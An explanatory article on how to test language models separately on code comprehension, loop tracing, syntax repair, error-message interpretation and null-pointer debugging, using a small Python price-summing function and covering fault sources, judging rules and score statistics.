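# Evaluating Language Models on Programming Sub-Tasks: Comprehension, Tracing, Syntax Repair, Error Messages and Null-Pointer Debugging

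## What the programming sub-tasks are and why they are tested separately

A large language model produces text, including code, in reply to a written request. Programmers and students ask these models to write new code, but they also paste in existing code and ask what it does, what it will print, why it will not start, what an error message means or why some value is missing. Answering each of these questions is a programming sub-task, which people can ask for and testers can score separately.

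A short function in Python, a widely used programming language, is enough to illustrate all five:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price <= limit:
            result += price
    return result
```

The function adds up the prices that do not exceed a limit. With prices of 4, 12 and 7 and a limit of 10, it skips the 12 and returns 11. A tester can start with a correct program like this, introduce one fault at a time, and ask the model for a different kind of help with each version. Because the program barely changes, differences in answer quality are due more to the kind of help requested than to the code.

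### How programs fail

Python first parses a file, splitting the text into names, numbers and symbols and working out how they fit together under the language's grammar, or syntax. A syntax error is a violation of that grammar. It stops the parse, so none of the program runs. Deleting the colon at the end of the `for` line causes a syntax error. Moving `result += price` left until it lines up with the `if` above it also causes one, because Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to determine which lines belong to a loop or a condition.

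Other indentation mistakes don't cause a syntax error. If `return result` moves four spaces to the right, it becomes part of the loop. The function then returns after the first price, so it gives 4 instead of 11 for the prices 4, 12 and 7. This is a logic error, meaning that the program runs without an error message but gives the wrong result. Programmers look for such errors with unit tests, which automatically check that a piece of code gives the expected result on a chosen input. A test with these three prices exposes the misplaced `return`, but a test with a single price of 4 does not, because the correct and faulty functions both return 4.

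A run-time error appears only once the program is running. Suppose the second price is missing and the list holds `None` in its place. `None` is Python's null value, a marker for the absence of a value (Java has `null`). The function adds the 4, reaches the `None`, cannot compare it with 10 and halts. Python then prints a traceback, which lists the chain of calls that led to the failure and ends with a message:

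`TypeError: '<=' not supported between instances of 'NoneType' and 'int'`

Java programmers call this kind of report a stack trace. They call the failure a null-pointer error, meaning that the program used an absent value as though it were present. Python has no error of that name and raises a `TypeError` or an `AttributeError` for the same fault.

### The five kinds of help

- Comprehension means saying in words what code does. A plain request is "What does this function do with a price above the limit?"
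- Loop tracing means following a loop pass by pass: "With prices 4, 12 and 7 and a limit of 10, what is `result` after the second pass?" (It is still 4.) The values of all the variables at one such point are the program state. A tester who asks only for the final result is asking for output prediction.
- Syntax and indentation repair means making a file parse again without altering what it was meant to do: "Python won't start this file. Can you fix it and leave the rest alone?"
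- Error-message interpretation means explaining what a message or traceback reports and where to look: "What is a `NoneType`, and which line is the problem?"
- Null-pointer debugging means finding out why a value is absent: "Why is one of my prices `None`, and where should I fix it?"

*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) divides the sub-tasks differently. It groups explaining functions, predicting behaviour and reasoning about unusual inputs together as comprehension, because all three require a model to interpret an existing program. Tracing is tested separately mainly because it has one exact answer that a computer can check, whereas two good explanations of the same function may have almost no words in common.

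The sub-tasks are also less distinct than they appear in the list. When a program crashes on a `None` price, a user might ask what the error message means or what caused the crash, and a good answer to one question may be a bad answer to the other. A model could explain the `TypeError` correctly and then propose skipping every price that is `None`. This stops the crash, but if the price was missing because a product name was misspelt, the program now gives a total that is too low, without an error message.

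### What the model may use

The conditions under which a model answers matter about as much as the request. In a model-only test, the model receives the program and the question but may not run code, search or use other tools, so anything it states about the program's behaviour has to come from the text it was given. An agent is a model inside a software system that lets it read files, run code, inspect the results and edit again over many steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark of model-only prediction, makes the same distinction and treats an agent's score as a property of the model and the system together.

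Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate steps before they answer. On that benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct output or program state in 74.8% of its answers with reasoning set high, and in 25.2% with reasoning at the provider's minimum. A claim that this model "can" or "cannot" follow code therefore means little without the reasoning setting. For the same reason, a scenario, meaning one test item, has to specify the tools allowed along with the program, the request, the context and the rule for judging the answer.

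### Why one coding score does not settle the matter

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a common scoring rule. In *Surveying the Benchmarking Landscape of Large Language Models in Code Intelligence*, Abdollahi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 142 papers from January 2020 to June 2025 and found 156 benchmarks covering 32 coding tasks. More than half of the benchmarks (86) test code generation, the writing of new code, and the other 70 cover all the remaining tasks. Python appears in 77% of the datasets.

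(The 156 are one survey's haul and not a census: Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility Matter*, examined 572 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. The lopsidedness is not peculiar to one count, though. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (2025) places about 60% of the benchmarks it reviewed in the phase where developers build the software, with 5% for working out requirements and 3% for design.)

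Evaluations of programming ability rely heavily on one test, SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 problem reports from 12 Python repositories (a repository is the full collection of a project's files). The model has to produce a change that resolves the reported problem and passes the project's tests. This takes several abilities at once, including understanding the report, finding the right file, writing the change and keeping to the expected format, but the score is a single percentage.

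Two models can get similar scores on a benchmark while solving different tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the top two open-source models on SWE-bench Verified and finds that both solved 175 tasks, one alone solved another 59, and the other alone solved another 55. Their totals are nearly equal, at 234 and 230, yet each model failed about a quarter of the tasks that the other solved. Some of this may be chance, since a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. Still, someone choosing between the two for a particular kind of problem would learn very little from the totals.

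Training a model for one benchmark can make it worse at other programming tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven publicly released models whose makers had trained them further on records of agents resolving SWE-bench-style problem reports. Each model was tested on four other tasks. Three came from Django, a large Python project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified: writing a method (a function belonging to a larger unit of code) from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a corrupted one using a stack trace. The fourth was a set of programming-contest problems. In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the further-trained model did worse than the model it was built from.

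Six of the seven models got worse at repair, the task closest to everyday debugging. OpenHands LM 32B rose from 7.0% to 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on Django repair. Part of that drop was due to formatting, because the model sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Skywork-SWE mostly followed the format but still fell from 47.4% to 41.8%. These are small open models by the standards of late 2026, and each result comes from a single run, so the smaller drops are weak evidence. But if the extra training had made the models better programmers in general, those with large gains on SWE-bench Verified, which draws heavily on Django, should also have improved on other Django tasks.

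The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the training. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained the Code World Model, described in *CWM*, partly on execution traces, which record the values of the variables after each line of a Python run. To find out what the traces contributed, the team ran an ablation, training several versions of a smaller model on different mixtures of data. All versions had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and shared the same first stage of training. The team tested each version on output prediction with CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and, after a further round of training on example answers, on repository repair with SWE-bench Verified.

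| Data added to the training mixture | Output prediction | Repository repair |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three special datasets | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, execution traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Adding execution traces raised output prediction scores by 29.3 percentage points but changed repository repair scores by only 0.2 points, or one task in 500. Adding records of agents at work raised repair by 3.7 points and output prediction by 0.6. The two scores mostly did not rise together, as they should have if both tests depended on one underlying coding ability.

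A model can still have both abilities. The finished Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and went through a further stage of reinforcement learning, scored 94.3% on output prediction and 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt per task. The ablation shows only that a model can get much better at predicting what code will do without its repair score improving, so testers have to measure each ability separately.

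A model's ability to explain can also differ from its ability to repair code. Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, built separate tests for writing code, repairing real students' mistakes and answering questions about programming concepts, all in OCaml, a less common language. Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, did about 20% better at repair than at writing code. It scored only 16.8% on the conceptual questions, compared with 58.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the gaps between models were wider on these questions than on the other tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but a free model that repairs code acceptably may still be a poor teacher for students.

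A sensible objection to testing sub-tasks separately is that better models tend to be better at nearly everything. Shibaev and colleagues accept this for models that are far apart in ability, such as a leading commercial system and a small open one. They dispute it for models with similar headline scores and models tuned for a particular test, where a buyer or a teacher most needs guidance.

### What is left to measure when agents can run the code

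By late 2026, agents handle software work far more complex than a six-line function. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their capabilities in this work are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. An agent with access to Python also doesn't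 need to predict what `total` returns, because it can call the function and read the result.

However, a long time horizon is a weak guide to how well a model handles short questions. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A request to explain a loop or fix a small file will often fall in that range or below it, so the time a person would need is a poor predictor of which requests will be harder for a model.

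AI models have also improved most reliably on tasks where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Explaining `total` to a beginner is far easier than either task but has the same problem, since no unit test can establish that an explanation is true, complete and clear to the person who asked.

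That matters most for learners, who often cannot check an explanation because they would need the understanding they are asking for. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers were incorrect, but people still preferred them more than 35% of the time because they were thorough and well phrased. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but fluent wording is no better a sign of a correct answer than it was then.

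Models are also often asked to help with code they cannot run. Someone may paste a function into a chat that has no tools, or the data file that triggers the fault may be on another machine. A reviewer may have only ten lines from a system that needs a company's database to start, or a stack trace from a customer's phone and no way to reproduce the crash. *CWM* lists tracing through code that cannot be executed among the possible uses of a model that predicts program states. In such cases the model can help only by reading the code, and a model-only test measures that ability directly.

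## How to build and score a test scenario

A scenario has six parts: a program, a fault (or deliberately none), a request, the accompanying context, the tools and settings the model gets, and a rule for judging the answer. The tester chooses them in roughly that order because the early choices limit the later ones. For example, the context can include a traceback only if the fault makes the program crash.

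The function `total` can serve as the base program for every sub-task. With the running sum shortened to `s`, it reads:

```python
def total(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price <= limit:
            s += price
    return s
```

Calling `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` gives 7, because the 9 is over the limit.

A function like this suits a test because it depends on nothing outside itself and always gives the same result for the same input. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* used only functions that met both conditions, and ran each one to get the correct answer. But short functions are easy, so a model that does well on `total` may still fail on longer code. In that paper's experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an older model, correctly predicted the output of 94% of the simplest functions but only 53% of the most complex ones.

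### Where the fault comes from

A tester can collect faults or inject them. Collected faults are mistakes that people made, such as those in student submissions or historical bugs that developers later fixed in software projects. An injected fault is a deliberate change to a correct program.

| Source | Realism | Known cause | Risk that the model saw it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student submissions | High, for help to beginners | Often not, and one program may have several faults | Low for unpublished coursework, uncertain for public collections |
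| Historical bugs | High, for professional work | Usually, from the developers' fix | High for well-known collections |
| Injected faults | Depends on the method | Yes, down to the line | Low for the fault itself, higher for the program around it |

Student submissions take the most work to prepare. Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2024), in *Using Program Repair as a Proxy for Language Models' Feedback Ability*, selected 370 incorrect programs from FalconCode, a public collection of first-year students' Python work. They left out exams and large projects, kept only each student's last incorrect attempt at an assignment, and dropped programs with the same structure as another. The last incorrect attempt is a fair guide to what a student still didn't understand, but keeping only that attempt probably removes many syntax errors, which students tend to fix along the way. Some students had chosen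 the wrong algorithm altogether. In those cases, there is no single correct repair to compare a model's answer with, and someone has to work out what is wrong with each program.

Historical bugs come with the developers' own fix and usually a test that exposes the fault, but models may have been trained on both. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found 80% of Defects4J, a widely used collection of 854 bugs from Java projects, in The Stack, a dataset that many model developers use for training. One model correctly predicted all of the next five tokens (word fragments) in the collection's code 82% of the time.

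De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested the effect of memorisation by replacing variable names with synonyms and restructuring buggy code without changing what it did. They then had seven models repair both versions. On Defects4J, every model did worse on the rewritten code, with average drops ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 16% for Llama 3.1. Memorisation is probably at least part of the explanation, because the drops were smaller on a collection of bugs from 2023 and correlated with how predictable the original code was to the models. Rewriting might also make code harder to repair whether or not it was memorised.

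Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 produced the developers' exact fix for one task, a check for a missing username or password, when given only the task's number and part of one sentence from its description. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled fixes from the benchmark. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it.

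A tester who injects a fault knows its cause and can put the same fault into many programs. *RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a parser to turn each file into a tree of its grammatical parts, then altered the text at a suitable point in the tree. The resulting faults cover 22 subtypes, and the type and line of each fault are recorded. *RepoDebug* used only repositories created since the start of 2022 so that models would be less likely to have seen the code, though that date offers little protection against the models of late 2026. The tester also chooses the mix of faults. In *RepoDebug*, 53% are syntax errors and 6% are logic errors, so an average over the whole set depends far more on syntax errors than on logic errors.

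The main doubt about injected faults is whether they are realistic. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared them with real bugs in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Twelve models reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs, one with a real bug (another language model's mistake) and one with an injected bug, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the injected bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a single wrong symbol is easy to spot, while a real bug sits in code that its author was trying to make look right. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its injected faults but defends their use because testers cannot control the causes of real bugs.

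There are ways to make injected faults more realistic:

- *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) counts the mistakes in real student programs and injects faults in the same proportions. Most categories end up within 2 percentage points of the real ones.
- Warschauer and Shi (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, had models write wrong submissions. Experts who did not know which were real found the two kinds functionally indistinguishable, although the harder problems produced less student-like errors.
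- Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, had a model write only the changes to a program. They did this because models that inject bugs often choose something too simple or leave the program as it was. The result was 12,629 faulty Python programs.
- *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) offers a check on realism: do the tests that expose a real bug also catch the injected ones? With its best method, they did for 94% of the real bugs in Defects4J.

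Injected faults are a better starting point than real ones for comparing sub-tasks, because the program stays nearly the same and the cause is certain. A smaller set of real faults can then show whether the scores are similar on those.

The tester also has to confirm that an injected fault changes the program's behavior. Changing `<=` to `<` in `total` affects the result only when a price equals the limit. `total([4, 9, 3], 5)` still gives 7, but a test such as `total([5], 5)` exposes the fault because it now gives 0 instead of 5. For this reason, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) keeps an injected bug only if the program then fails its unit tests.

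### What the model reads

A prompt can reveal part of the answer. For example, "Fix the bug in this function" reveals that there is a bug. Liu and colleagues instead asked whether the code contained any errors, but also listed the possible error types. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer.

Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reason also affects the score. Mahmud's standard request asked for a verdict (correct or buggy) and then a reason. Asking for the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in three models that normally answered briefly. Telling the same models to trace the logic step by step did not help when they still had to give the verdict first. In 15 answers, a model gave a verdict and then gave reasons for the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, called a circuit correct and then explained why it was buggy. A tester who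 compares two sub-tasks should therefore ask for the verdict and reason in the same order in both.

The context makes an even bigger difference, because it determines what the model has to work out for itself. For this reason, scores from the following three repair tests are not comparable. De Koning and colleagues supplied the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the stack trace. Shibaev and colleagues supplied a whole file and a stack trace, so the model also had to find the broken method. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a problem report and the full repository, but not the tests.

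A scenario with a logic error needs to specify the intended behaviour, because the code alone may not show that anything is wrong. If `total` compares each price with the limit using `<`, a reader can't tell whether the programmer meant to exclude a price equal to the limit. The scenario can make this clear with a sentence such as "Add up the prices that do not exceed the limit", or with a test that includes a price equal to the limit.

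### Settings, and a rule fixed in advance

For a model-only test, the tester switches off every tool and records the reasoning mode. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends also recording the company that runs the model and the sampling temperature. The same model can perform differently across providers, and the temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, so a score based on one answer per item depends partly on chance.

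The tester should write the judging rule before reading any answers. Suppose a model says that `total` "adds up the prices under the limit". Strictly speaking, this is wrong because `total` also includes prices equal to the limit. A grader with no fixed rule might accept this error in a fluent answer but mark it wrong in a clumsy one.

NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of how to report the results before the model to be tested arrives. Rubrics and requests usually need some trial and error, which the guidance says to do on items that won't count towards the final score. It describes tuning on the final items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency, also puts choosing what to measure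 first.

### Five scenarios from one program

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to measure the components of an ability separately. With `total`, that takes one scenario per sub-task. The last two need some code that calls the function:

```python
catalogue = {"tea": 4, "jam": 9, "rice": 3}
order = ["tea", "jam", "rcie"]
prices = [catalogue.get(name) for name in order]
print(total(prices, 5))
```

`catalogue.get(name)` looks up a price and returns `None` if the name is not in the catalogue. Because "rice" is misspelled in the order, the prices are 4, 9 and `None`, and `total` crashes on its third pass with the `TypeError` about `'<='` and `'NoneType'`.

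| Sub-task | Request | Context | Expected answer | Judging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What does this function return?" | The correct function | The sum of the prices that do not exceed the limit | Rubric: says that it adds up prices and leaves out those above the limit; wrong if it also leaves out a price equal to the limit |
| Loop tracing | "For `total([4, 9, 3], 5)`, what is `s` after each pass? Give three numbers." | The correct function | 4, 4, 7 | Exact match, ignoring spaces |
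| Syntax repair | "Python won't start this file. Can you fix it and leave the rest alone?" | The function without the colon on the `for` line | The same function with the colon restored | The file parses, the unit tests pass and no other line has changed |
| Error-message interpretation | "What does this message mean, and which line raised it?" | The function, the calling code and the traceback | On the `if` line, Python tried to compare `None` with a number | Rubric: gives both the meaning and the line, and says nothing false |
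| Null-pointer debugging | "Why is one of my prices `None`, and where should I fix it?" | The function, the calling code and the traceback | The order misspells "rice", so the lookup finds no price; correct the spelling | Rubric for the cause; the corrected program prints 7 |

The last two scenarios show the model the same code and traceback, so any difference in success comes from the request and its judging rule. The last rule also rejects a repair that only makes `total` skip every `None`, because the program then prints 4.

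### Controls

A control is a version of a scenario with one thing changed, so the tester can see what the change does. Three controls are worth adding to almost any set of scenarios.

**A correct program** serves as a control. The tester sends the intact function with the same complaint, "Python won't start this file", and the model should leave the code alone and say that it looks fine. Without this control, a model that finds fault with everything would score well. In Mahmud's benchmark, which pairs every buggy design with a correct one for the same specification, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

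In the null-pointer scenario, the tester removes the traceback and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model still finds the misspelling, it probably did not need the traceback. In the error-message scenario, the same change leaves the user asking about a message that isn't there. The model passes if it asks for the message and fails if it explains a made-up one.

Users often have a theory about what is causing a bug, so a tester can add a wrong hint to the null-pointer request, such as "I think the problem is that `s` starts at 0." The actual cause, a misspelling, and the expected answer stay the same. The tester then compares the model's success with and without the hint. If the model finds the misspelling only without the hint, it will be less useful to a beginner than its ordinary score implies.

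### Ways of judging an answer

Running tests is the natural way to judge a repair, but an incorrect program can still pass. If the only test is `total([4, 9, 3], 5)`, a function that always returns 7 will pass it. De Koning and colleagues follow earlier work in calling a repair "plausible" if it passes the tests, and "correct" only if it behaves the same as the developers' fix. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates a false-pass rate of only 1.85% in its own data.

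Good repairs can also fail a scenario's tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The share for all 500 tasks is probably lower, since o3 had trouble with these 138. Some tests were too narrow and required a detail the description never mentioned. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that used another name failed. Others were too wide and checked behaviour that nobody had asked for. For `total`, a test that inspects the name `s` would be too narrow, and a test that expects the function to skip `None` would be too wide.

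**Exact match** works when there is one right answer, as in loop tracing. The tester has to decide which differences to ignore. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* ignored spacing, quotation style and the capitalisation of true and false, but marked an answer wrong if it contained any explanation. This is defensible because the prompt asked for the value alone, but some of the errors may come from models that predicted the value correctly and didn't follow the instructions.

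Exact match also cannot show how the model got its answer. A model that misreads `total` as leaving out the highest price will also answer 4, 4, 7 for the prices 4, 9 and 3. With 4, 9 and 8, the function returns 4 but the misreading gives 12. Choosing inputs for which likely misreadings give wrong answers takes no extra work and makes the test much more informative.

**A human with a rubric** can judge explanations. In the same study, the 60 questions about meaning had reference answers that listed the essential points, and an answer passed only if it contained all of them and no contradiction. A second person independently graded a random 20% of the answers to check that the rubric gave the same results for different graders.

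The usual statistic for this is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each accept 80 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the answers. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The correction matters most when the graders accept nearly every answer. If both accept 95 of 100, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa just below zero.

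The study reports a high kappa of 0.86, but this is based on only 24 answers (20% of the 120 that two models gave to 60 questions), so one more disagreement would have lowered it by roughly 0.1. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the rubric is good. Two graders can agree perfectly while using a rubric that omits whether a beginner would understand the explanation.

**A model as judge** is far cheaper than human graders when there are thousands of explanations. Koutcheme and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether each explanation of a student's program covered all the faults and whether it mentioned any that did not exist. It rated GPT-4-turbo's explanations complete 99.2% of the time, but this figure calls for caution because the two models come from the same family. Oddly, GPT-4 found invented faults in just 0.5% of the explanations from Gemma-7b, a small model that could repair only a third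 of the programs, compared with 36.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemma may really have invented so few faults, or something in its style may have led GPT-4 to rate it too favorably. To find out, people would have to grade a sample of the same explanations, a check that NAAIMES recommends for every model judge.

Mahmud took more precautions when auditing the reasons that models gave for calling a design buggy. Two judge models from different companies saw the specification, the correct and buggy versions and the output of the failing test, but not which model had written the explanation. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation that the judges had labelled false. All three judges were also among the twelve models under test, so the judging wasn't fully independent. The audit found that Llama 3.3 70B named the actual defect in only 41% of the buggy designs, although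 it called 74% of them buggy.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of 200 items. Another 200 items of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard estimate of how different. For a success rate p on n items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.65 × 0.35/200) ≈ 0.034

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. That is about 6.6 points, so the interval runs from 58.4% to 71.6%. Halving it would take four times as many items. If the tester uses 150 of the 200 items to tune the requests and reports only the other 50, the margin doubles to about 13 points.

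This interval estimates the model's accuracy on similar programs in general. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes that from accuracy on the particular items in the test. If only those items matter, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, so the interval should be narrower. Most readers will care more about general accuracy, since they will use the model on programs other than those 200.

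The simple margin-of-error formula is unreliable on small sets. In the *Complexity-Aware* study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered all 20 questions about the simplest functions correctly, and the formula gives that score a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for anything under a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, one of the methods in the software that *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes, gives a more believable range of 84% to 100% for the same result. For a score of 65% on 200 items, it gives 58.2% to 71.3%, almost the same range as the simple formula, so the choice of method hardly matters at that size.

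### Comparing two conditions on the same items

Suppose the tester runs the same 200 items with and without the traceback. The model succeeds on 130 with it (65%) and 118 without it (59%). If these results came from two separate sets of 200 items, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points, and the tester could not tell whether the traceback helped.

But the items are the same, so the tester can look at them one by one:

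| | Succeeds without traceback | Fails without traceback |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with traceback** | 110 | 20 |
| **Fails with traceback** | 8 | 62 |

McNemar's test uses only the 28 items on which the two conditions differ. The other 172 were easy or hard enough to come out the same both times, and so carry no information about the difference. If the traceback made no difference, the 28 should split about evenly. The statistic is

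(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144/28 ≈ 5.1

Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the traceback had no effect, so it probably helps. The paired estimate of its effect is 6 points, plus or minus about 5, so the benefit could be small or large.

There are stricter versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would lower the statistic here to 4.3. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), about a Yiddish language model, calculates the exact probability instead. In 28 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is 3.6%. All three versions agree in this case. Chandrahas uses the exact version when fewer than 25 items differ.

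A tester with five sub-tasks and several models will make dozens of such comparisons, and about one in 20 will pass the 5% threshold even if the models perform equally well. In Chandrahas's analysis of a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons.

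### Why variants of one program are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the items are independent, but scenarios made from one base program are not. If a model misreads the condition in `total`, it will probably get several of the variants wrong.

Suppose the 200 items are 40 base programs in five variants each. If a model always succeeded or failed on all five variants together, the test would contain only 40 separate results, and the margin of error on a score of 65% would be almost 15 points instead of 6.6. Real cases fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same program, the margin is about 11 points. Miller measured the effect on existing tests. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so it is much like a set of program variants. Its standard error nearly doubled once the calculation took the grouping into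 account. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

One remedy is to resample whole groups. The tester draws 40 programs at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all five variants of each, and computes the score. The tester repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with reworded versions of the same question, for the same reason.

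Grouping also weakens the comparison between real and injected bugs in *RTLReviewBench*. The 504 results in each condition come from 12 models reviewing the same 42 designs, so a few unusual designs could account for much of the gap between 28 misses on real bugs and 9 on injected ones. Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than injected ones, but those same few designs could also explain that agreement.

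Tuning on items related to those in the final test can also inflate the score. When Shibaev and colleagues divided Django's code into training and test sets, they kept all classes that inherit code from one another in the same set. A tester who tries out requests on one faulty version of `total` should likewise keep every other version out of the final test.

The five scenarios built on `total` therefore count as one program, no matter how many controls the tester adds. To show that a model traces loops better than it explains error messages, the tester would need to build the same scenarios from many base programs.

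## Explaining what code does

"Can you explain this code?" is the vaguest of the five requests because the person asking may want to know any of several things. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* covers questions about the purpose of a function, the role of a variable, and behaviour at an edge case, meaning an input at or near a boundary. Another kind of question is whether two programs are equivalent, meaning they give the same result for every input.

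For `total`, the four could look like this:

| Kind | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "What is this function for?" | It adds up the prices that do not exceed the limit. |
| Variable role | "What does `s` hold during the loop?" | The sum of the accepted prices so far. It starts at 0 and ends as the result. |
| Edge case | "What happens to a price equal to the limit? What does an empty list give?" | The function counts that price. An empty list gives 0. |
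| Equivalence | "With whole-number prices, does `total_sorted` always return the same as `total`?" | Yes. |

The last question needs a second program:

```python
def total_sorted(prices, limit):
    s = 0
    for price in sorted(prices):
        if price > limit:
            break
        s += price
    return s
```

The `break` ends the loop at the first price over the limit. This is safe because sorting puts all the cheaper prices first. Without `sorted`, the loop would stop at the 9 in the list 4, 9, 3 and return 4 instead of 7. Deleting that one word therefore also gives the tester a non-equivalent program. The question is limited to whole numbers because adding decimals in a different order can change the last digit.

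### Why a fluent paraphrase is weak evidence

Suppose a model answers the purpose question like this: "The function starts a running total at zero, goes through each price, compares it with the limit, adds the qualifying prices and returns the result." This is true, and a lenient grader would accept it. But it would also be true if the code used `<` instead of `<=`, because "qualifying" doesn't specify which prices are included. A model can write such an answer by translating each line into English, without working out what the lines do together.

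The tester can check whether the model noticed a particular detail by comparing its answer with a version of the program that gets that detail wrong. If the answer fits both versions, it gives no evidence that the model noticed the detail. An edge-case question tests this more directly, since a model can't answer it by restating the code.

The results by question type are consistent with this. In the complexity-aware study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about purpose, 18 of 20 about variable roles and 16 of 20 about edge cases. CodeLlama got 17, 16 and 13. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but both models did best on purpose and worst on edge cases, and each question type had about the same share of difficult functions.

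### Reporting results by difficulty

The study, from September 2026, sorts its functions by two measures of structure. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw each step as a box and each possible move between steps as an arrow. With E arrows, N boxes and P separate pieces, the complexity is

E − N + 2P

`total` has five boxes (set `s` to 0, take the next price, compare, add, return), six arrows and one piece, which gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Counting the decision points, such as `if`, `for`, `while`, `and` and `or`, and adding 1 gives the same number more quickly. Nesting depth is the largest number of loops and conditions that sit inside one another. In `total`, the `if` is inside the `for`, so the depth is 2.

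When the two measures give different bands, the function goes into the higher one. `total` has Low cyclomatic complexity but Medium nesting depth, so it counts as Medium.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
| Nesting depth | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| Functions for output prediction | 108 | 120 | 72 |
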